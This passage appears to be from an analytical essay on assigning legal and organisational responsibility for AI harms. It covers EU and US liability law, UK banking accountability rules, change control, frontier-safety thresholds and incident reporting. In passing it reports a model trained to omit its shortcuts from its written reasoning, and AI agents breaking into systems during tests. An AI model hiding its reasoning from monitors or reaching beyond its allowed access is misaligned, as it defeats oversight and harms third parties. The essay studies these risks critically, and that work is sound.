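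Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must document each model and tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do. Models that could pose systemic risks carry further duties, including testing for those risks and reducing them. As *Catastrophic Liability* notes, these further duties depend on a model's computing power and capability as well as on how people use it. This makes sense because a general model can develop a dangerous ability that nobody trained it to have. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

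The AI Act allows fines but does not compensate the pianist. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims bring fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, but the victim would still have had to establish the fault. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argued that this would put people at a severe disadvantage in cases about general-purpose systems, and called for strict liability instead.

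The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims for financial loss or discrimination still depend largely on national rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links renewed calls for a law to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing. The new Product Liability Directive gives weaker protection at that stage, because a developer has a defence if it hadn't yet placed the model on the market or put it into service. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to try again. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The Directive already covers an AI product that injures someone at home, so the stronger argument for another law is that the Directive leaves out other losses.

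### Market shares and American lawsuits

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later nobody could say whose pills her mother had taken. California's Supreme Court let Sindell sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would have to pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills.

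If her loss was $100,000 and she sued companies with 40%, 30% and 10% of the market, she would get $80,000. The court later confirmed that no company pays more than its own share, so the victim bears the shares of companies she can't sue. Over many cases, each company should pay for roughly the harm it caused, as long as all the products are equally dangerous.

That condition held fairly well for DES, because the companies made it to the same formula. AI models differ, so a developer with half the market may cause far more or far less than half the harm. The closest match to DES might be a fault that several models inherited from one dataset, although some would probably show it more strongly than others. Jotwell still lists market-share liability, alongside joint and several liability, among the useful approaches for AI.

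American courts are also working out whether AI is a product. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine made similar claims against OpenAI in California, including that ChatGPT's design was defective.

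Congress could settle the question by statute. Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* describes the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would class AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, so a firm that fine-tunes a model could count as a developer.

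Two newer draft bills focus on people who never agreed to deal with the AI. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help such people sue the developer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the final text matches that description, an organisation whose systems a model broke into during a test might not have to find the engineer who left the connection on, and proof that nobody intended the break-in would support its claim.

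Neither draft is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and the states' freedom to adopt stronger rules. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress also create a duty to test for emergent capabilities, and that the law assign liability to a person or company when a model acts without human oversight.

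### Does liability reach the companies that could prevent the harm?

A victim who can sue anyone involved will usually sue whoever is easiest to find and able to pay. The pianist would probably sue the shop, and the AI company might never hear from her. The shop's suppliers have little reason to change anything if the shop can't recover the money from them. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that small companies that serve customers directly may lack the power or the access to fix every risk. Making such a company pay doesn't give it any control over the model.

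Whether the shop can recover depends on its contracts and on national law. The European Parliament and Council protected victims from terms that exclude liability, but let small software suppliers agree with their customers that the customer won't seek repayment from them. This was meant to encourage innovation, since one claim could ruin a small supplier, but it also gives the supplier less reason to be careful. A large AI company's standard terms can do more damage, because the shop can't negotiate them. A model bill for US states by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that push a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. Under the bill, developers, distributors and deployers could all be jointly and severally liable, with final shares based on what each contributed.

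Market-share liability weakens incentives in another way. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one carelessly causes ten injuries a year while the other causes two. Each pays for six. If the first developer prevented all ten of its injuries, it would still pay for one, so it would save only half the damages for the injuries it prevented.

Another answer is to put liability on the developer alone. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that the creators of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. A second model bill, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would impose strict liability on leading developers but not on the companies that integrate and deploy their models. That gives the most powerful company in the chain a strong reason to be careful. But under such a bill,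 the software firm in the shop's chain would pay nothing for leaving the order table open, although it could have closed it in a minute. A victim would have to sue that firm for negligence, which the bill still allows.

### Open-source developers

A volunteer who publishes a free tool can't buy insurance against everything that strangers might do with it. The European Parliament and Council therefore exempted free and open-source software from product liability rules when people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product and a flaw injures someone, the company is liable rather than the volunteer. This is sensible because the company earns money from the product and can test it. The outcome is less clear when a large company gives a model away to attract customers for its other services, since a free product can still be part of a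 business.

The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill is much tougher on models whose parameters anyone can download. For five years after release, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or its derivatives. The IBM model that Laufer and colleagues traced had 146 derivatives, and IBM couldn't recall them if one proved dangerous. Supporters can reply that this is why a developer should take more care before release. Limiting liability to "reasonably foreseeable" harm reduces the burden, but it brings back the question of what the developer ought to have known, which is what makes negligence difficult.

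### Losses too large to insure, and harm without a victim

Companies usually handle strict liability by buying insurance, which works well when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 25, which would cost it €25 million. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same model and fail only when it does, the average cost is the same, but in one year out of 100, on average, the insurer faces €1 billion in claims. An insurer that can't tell which model its customers use may refuse to cover AI, or go bankrupt when the claims arrive.

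The threat of having to pay also stops working once a loss exceeds what a developer owns. Take a developer with €10 billion and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing €1 trillion of harm. The average harm is €1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own average cost is only €10 million. A safety measure that removed the danger for €100 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the developer ten times what the developer would save. Strict liability can't correct this on its own, because it doesn't give the developer any more money to lose. Member states may set up funds for victims who have no solvent company to claim from, but the Directive doesn't require them to, and these funds compensate victims without making anyone more careful.

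Some risks in an AI pipeline have no claimant. When a training error at Google taught a model to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning, nobody was injured and no property was damaged. If many such errors made AI harder to monitor everywhere, each would be too small and too far from any accident to support a claim. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe also has no claimant, because everybody loses a little and no one can point to a defective product. A regulator can fine a company without anyone showing a loss, but only for breaking a rule that already exists.

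## Which rules and procedures make someone responsible in advance?

A rule can give someone a duty before anything goes wrong, so that holding them responsible doesn't depend on finding a decision afterwards. British financial regulators do this by making a named person responsible for each part of a bank. Engineers do it by requiring a particular person to approve a change before it goes ahead. Ingredient lists and incident reports work less directly, by telling people about a risk so that ignorance becomes a much weaker excuse.

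### A named owner for every part of a bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019.

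The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, describes the rules for senior managers at these firms in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). A regulator approves each senior manager before she starts. The firm writes a statement of her responsibilities and a map showing how the managers' responsibilities fit together. It must assign certain responsibilities, such as outsourcing, to someone. Each manager must then take reasonable steps to keep her area under control.

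This covers every way a risk can enter, because she answers for her area whether the fault came from a default, a supplier or a subordinate. But she isn't strictly liable, so if a supplier's update breaks something despite sensible checks, she has still done her duty.

A case at TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, resembles the problem of relying on an AI model hosted by another company. In April 2018, TSB moved to a new IT platform that depended on an outside supplier. The platform failed immediately, and the bank didn't return to normal until December. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had assured the board that the supplier was ready without making sure that TSB had enough evidence of its own. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620. It didn't have to show that he had caused the fault or knowingly accepted the risk, because he was responsible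 for asking the supplier whether it was ready.

Critics worry that named owners become scapegoats, a more official version of Elish's moral crumple zone. In this case the regulators also punished the bank, fining TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times the man's fine. The worry is more serious when a company names someone who can't stop a release. British banks have to name people in charge, but a furniture shop that copied the idea could easily pick a junior employee with no power to switch the assistant off.

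### Does naming an owner work?

The PRA surveyed 140 firms for its evaluation, and 94% of the senior managers who responded thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. This evidence is weak because the firms were answering their regulator and the supervisors were judging their own work. The PRA also advises caution about the survey of firms. A separate survey of bank employees is more useful. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The regime may have caused some of that rise, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

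Senior managers are rarely punished. In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of disciplinary action against senior managers 16 times. There were some 7,850 senior manager positions, so this is about one notification a year for every 2,200 positions. McNulty reports in *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low* that the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), heard of more than 15,000 incidents of misconduct in three years, of which 96 concerned senior leaders.

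The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, gives the outcomes of 30 investigations into senior managers that closed between 2022 and 2024. Two (7%) ended in a fine or public censure, and 28 ended in no formal action. The rate was much higher across all the cases the FCA closed. According to the law firm Linklaters, 42% led to enforcement action in 2024/25 and 56% the year after. The two sets of figures cover different periods and may count cases differently.

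The small number of punishments could mean that managers now behave better, as a supporter can argue, or that nobody carries out the threat, as a critic can. Enforcement is also slow. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* reports that the 101 FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. A supplier that updates its model every week would make about 270 updates in that time.

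### "Reasonable steps" when the model changes every week

That frequency is also a problem for the standard itself. Speaking for the FCA in *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills (2026) asked what "reasonable steps" would mean when a firm relies on a model that updates weekly and contains parts the firm doesn't control, but he left the question open.

Senior managers at financial firms know that they are responsible when their firms use AI, but not how much checking is enough. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need about AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026) in October, with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among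 its three main subjects. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle argued that the FCA's publication sheds little light on what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use AI agents.

The problem of many hands can also recur when a system has several named owners. A bank's lending assistant might concern the heads of lending, technology and compliance, and each could assume that another had asked about updates. The remedy is to make one of them responsible for the whole assistant, including its suppliers.

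### Change control

An owner can still miss a change that nobody tells her about. Under change control, nobody may alter a working system until a named person has reviewed the change and its test results and approved it. This rule is aimed at dependency drift, but it also covers inherited faults if the company treats a new dataset or base model as a change.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the updates they expect to make, how they will test them and what could go wrong. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, though larger changes may still need one. Manufacturers who write a plan have to think about drift before it happens, but only about the kinds they can foresee.

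The best-known evidence on approvals in ordinary software comes from *Accelerate* (2018), in which Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported on surveys of software teams. Teams that needed approval from a manager or committee outside the team released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Outside approvers, who were far from the code and relied on forms, apparently caught few problems. Forsgren and her co-authors preferred review by a colleague, backed by automatic tests. However, their data are correlations from self-reports, and companies may require outside approval where changes are riskier, so the approvals could have helped more than the comparison suggests.

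A company can check whether approval has become a formality by counting refusals. If 1% of proposed changes are bad, an approver who has passed 300 in a row has probably let a bad one through, because the chance that all 300 were good is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The company can also slip in a few changes it knows are faulty and count how many the approver catches.

Change control fails when the change never reaches the approver. A shop can't hold back a model that its supplier replaces without notice. Either the contract has to guarantee a fixed version, or the shop has to run regular checks like those of Chauvin and colleagues and treat any shift as a change that needs approval.

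### Approvals that expire

Some risks grow even when no component changes. Putting an end date on an approval addresses these risks because someone has to decide again when it expires. This works well for standing permissions and old defaults, such as the assistant's access to the order table.

British financial firms must certify each year that staff who rank below senior managers but could do significant harm are still fit for their jobs. In the government's consultation, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), large firms said they carried out thousands of individual assessments that added little value, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. The government intends to remove the annual requirement from the statute and let the regulators set a more flexible one. A minority of respondents objected that this could weaken accountability below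 the top level.

The regulators can also approve a senior manager for a limited time, but the PRA found that they had used this power much less often than planned. The rules had made expiry awkward for senior managers, a small group where one review might matter, while making it routine for the large group, where it produced paperwork.

The same trade-off applies to software. Suppose the furniture shop's software firm renews its approval of each of its 200 components once a year, and each review takes an hour. The reviews take 200 hours a year, and a risk that appears at a random time goes unreviewed for six months on average. Quarterly reviews would cut that delay to about six weeks but take 800 hours a year, roughly half an engineer's working year. If the firm does quarterly reviews only for the ten components that can read customers' data or change without notice, those reviews take 40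 hours a year, and the reviewers are more likely to read what they sign.

What happens when nobody renews access also matters. If access to the order table ends automatically, the assistant stops working and someone has to decide whether to renew it. An expiry date that only triggers an email reminder has no effect if nobody reads the email, because access continues.

A safe default forces a decision with less work, because nobody has to review anything until somebody wants the risky setting. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, will generally require makers of connected products to ship them with secure defaults. People can still switch the safe setting off, as they can with PyTorch and Ollama.

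### Capability thresholds

Change control checks whether an update breaks something, so it can miss a dangerous new capability. AI developers try to deal with emergent capabilities by writing thresholds into their safety frameworks. Each threshold describes a capability, such as giving a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards the company must have in place once a model has that capability.

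Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This is some evidence that thresholds work as intended, because the policy required people at the company to decide before release how to handle an ability that nobody had chosen.

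The main objection is that the company that reaches a threshold can also rewrite it. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with its stricter safeguards, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, arguing in part that pausing while less careful developers continued wouldn't make the world safer.

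Developers reply that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure these abilities, and that it would be foolish to keep a bad rule just for consistency. That is fair, and a public change of policy is at least an identifiable decision. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a threshold that the developer can move under pressure, and such a threshold can also drift, as the O-ring standard did.

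Three sets of rules now limit this freedom, mostly by making it visible.

| | Who must act | What the developer must do | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a similar framework, and report to a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
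| The EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | Define levels of risk in advance and decide whether the risk is acceptable before release | The Commission can enforce the AI Act's underlying duties |

None of these rules tells a developer where to set its thresholds. Under SB 53, a company that writes a vague framework and follows it has complied. A $1 million fine is also less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company required to have a framework. Still, the law improves on a voluntary promise because it obliges the company to follow its framework and to give reasons for changing it.

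The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the organisation. They must define who owns a risk, who oversees its management and who provides independent assurance, and they must give these people enough resources. This resembles a bank's responsibilities map, except that no regulator approves the people. A developer can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

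### Lists of ingredients

An owner can take reasonable steps only for components she knows she has. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials also lists datasets, base models and the steps that turned one into another.

The need for complete lists of software components became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record events. Many organisations didn't know which of their products contained it. One US government department told investigators that it had spent 33,000 hours responding, or about a year's work for 20 people. With complete lists, it could have found much of the affected software by searching them, though it would still have had to repair that software.

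In a Linux Foundation survey published in 2022, almost half of 412 organisations said they used lists of software components somewhere in their business. A 2023 study by Boming Xia and colleagues, based on 17 interviews with practitioners and a survey of 65 others, found that most outside components still came without such a list. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to list at least the components they include directly. The firm would therefore have to list the assistant's 200 components only if it had chosen them itself, rather than received them inside other components.

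The lists are also often wrong. Sheng Yu and colleagues (2024) ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects and found that the generators frequently listed different components or versions for the same project. An engineer who searches an incomplete list for a faulty component may conclude that her project is safe. Generators have even less information about AI, because they depend on what developers choose to disclose.

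A list of a system's components doesn't make anyone responsible. If it shows that a base model was trained on LAION-5B, the buyer can still ignore that, but someone who had the list on file and a duty to read it can't later claim not to have known. For a hosted model, the list may give only a name that stays the same after the model is updated.

### Reports of small failures

Assigning owners, requiring approval and keeping lists all depend on someone suspecting a problem in the right place. Incident reporting can reveal risks that no one suspected, including small errors that each organisation has come to tolerate.

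The aviation industry learned from a crash why someone should be responsible in advance for sharing safety warnings. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

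The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces the rules for American pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The next year, NASA took over the reports as a neutral party. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The system has since collected more than two million reports.

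Fear of punishment strongly affects whether people report their mistakes. In 2001, Denmark passed a law protecting people who reported mistakes in aviation. Its air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed 980 in the first year under the new law. The number rose because controllers had previously kept most of their mistakes to themselves.

If people don't report AI failures, a widespread fault could take much longer to discover. Suppose an update makes a safety filter fail in one conversation out of 10,000, and 500 shops each have 1,000 conversations a month. Each shop has a failure about every ten months and will probably dismiss it as a fluke, but together the shops have 50 a month. If they report 10% of these to a shared database, a report arrives about every six days, and somebody could spot the pattern within weeks. If fear of blame cuts reporting to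 1%, a report arrives about every two months.

The laws on frontier AI require developers to report incidents, but mostly serious ones. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and the EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Critical incidents under SB 53 include a loss of control that injures someone, but not a filter that stops working unnoticed. These rules would not cover most near misses, which are what made aviation reporting valuable.

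### Investigators who can't punish

Outside investigators also examine airline accidents. Under international rules, their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't fine anyone, and courts can't admit its reports as evidence in claims for damages. The NTSB says recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. This is decent evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how many accidents the recommendations prevented, and flying also became safer for many other reasons.

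The US government tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts. In 2024 it found that a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. No individual decision explained the intrusion, and investigators of accumulated risk should be able to produce findings like this. But the board couldn't compel testimony, and in January 2025 a new administration dismissed its members in the middle of another investigation. An investigator needs legal independence as well as expertise. Most of what outsiders know about the AI failures involving Grok, Claude and GPT-4o comes from the companies that caused them.

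### Can the same system blame people and learn from them?

A named owner who may be fined has a reason to discourage bad news. The 16 notifications about senior managers might reflect good behaviour or firms' reluctance to start an official record. The Danish figures make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

In aviation, a controller who reports an honest mistake keeps his job, while one who was drunk or hid the mistake doesn't. Safety researchers call this approach a just culture. It is hardest to apply to people who took a shortcut that everybody takes, and it works only if staff trust whoever decides what gets punished.

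Punishing owners for failing to find out about problems reduces the conflict. The PRA fined Abarca for not getting enough assurance, so a manager who wants to avoid a similar fine has a reason to ask more questions and welcome reports. That incentive disappears if regulators fine managers for every failure that a report reveals. It is therefore safer for engineers to report to a neutral body separate from the regulator, and for the regulator to judge the owner on whether she set up checks and acted on what she heard.

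Counts of reported incidents can also mislead. In 1996 Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there felt safe enough to report them. A regulator who rewarded companies for low counts could end up favoring those whose staff are afraid to report problems.

### One broken filter, eight mechanisms

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant uses a hosted model that labels every draft answer "safe" or "unsafe". The software firm's filter removes drafts labelled "unsafe" and passes everything else. On 1 March the AI company updates the model, and the labels change to "allow" and "refuse". The filter finds nothing labelled "unsafe", so it removes nothing. On 20 March a customer asks how to get mould off a headboard. The assistant tells her to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined, and she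 ends up in hospital.

| Mechanism | Who becomes responsible | When |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The software firm's head of products | On her appointment, before 1 March |
| Change control | The engineer who must approve the new version | Before the update, if the firm can hold it back |
| Approval that expires every year | The engineer who renews it | Six months after the update, on average |
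| Safe default in the filter | The engineer on duty | Within hours of the update |
| Capability threshold | Nobody | Never, because the model gained no dangerous ability |
| Bill of materials | Nobody by itself | Useful only once someone suspects the model |
| Incident reporting | Whoever receives the first warning | Possibly before 20 March |
| Independent investigation | Whoever must answer its recommendations | Months after 20 March |

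The head of products is answerable from the start, but on 1 March she doesn't know that anything has happened. Whether she took reasonable steps depends on what she did earlier. If she never asked how the AI company announces updates, she is in much the same position as Abarca. If she asked and got a contractual promise of notice, but the AI company broke it, most of the responsibility moves to that company.

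Change control gives the earliest warning if the firm has pinned the model version. An engineer who tested the new model with 100 dangerous questions would see the filter stop none of them, and he could refuse the update the same afternoon. If the update is silent, nobody asks him to approve it, though an hourly check on the model's output might alert him within a day or two.

Changing the filter's default would make the largest difference for the least work. If the firm had written the filter to pass only drafts labelled "safe", the update would have blocked every answer, and customers would have complained within hours. The engineer on duty might then have switched the filter off to get the assistant working again. That would have been dangerous, but the firm could have identified who made the decision and when.

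If another shop had noticed and reported a strange answer on 5 March, the software firm could have had a warning two weeks before the injury. A bill of materials would have helped the firm find which of its other products used the same model. If the other shop had kept quiet for fear of blame, the hospital's report would have been the first.

An investigation comes too late to help this customer, but investigators could still recommend that every such filter block answers whose label it doesn't recognise. A firm that read the recommendation and didn't change its own filter would be deciding to accept the risk.
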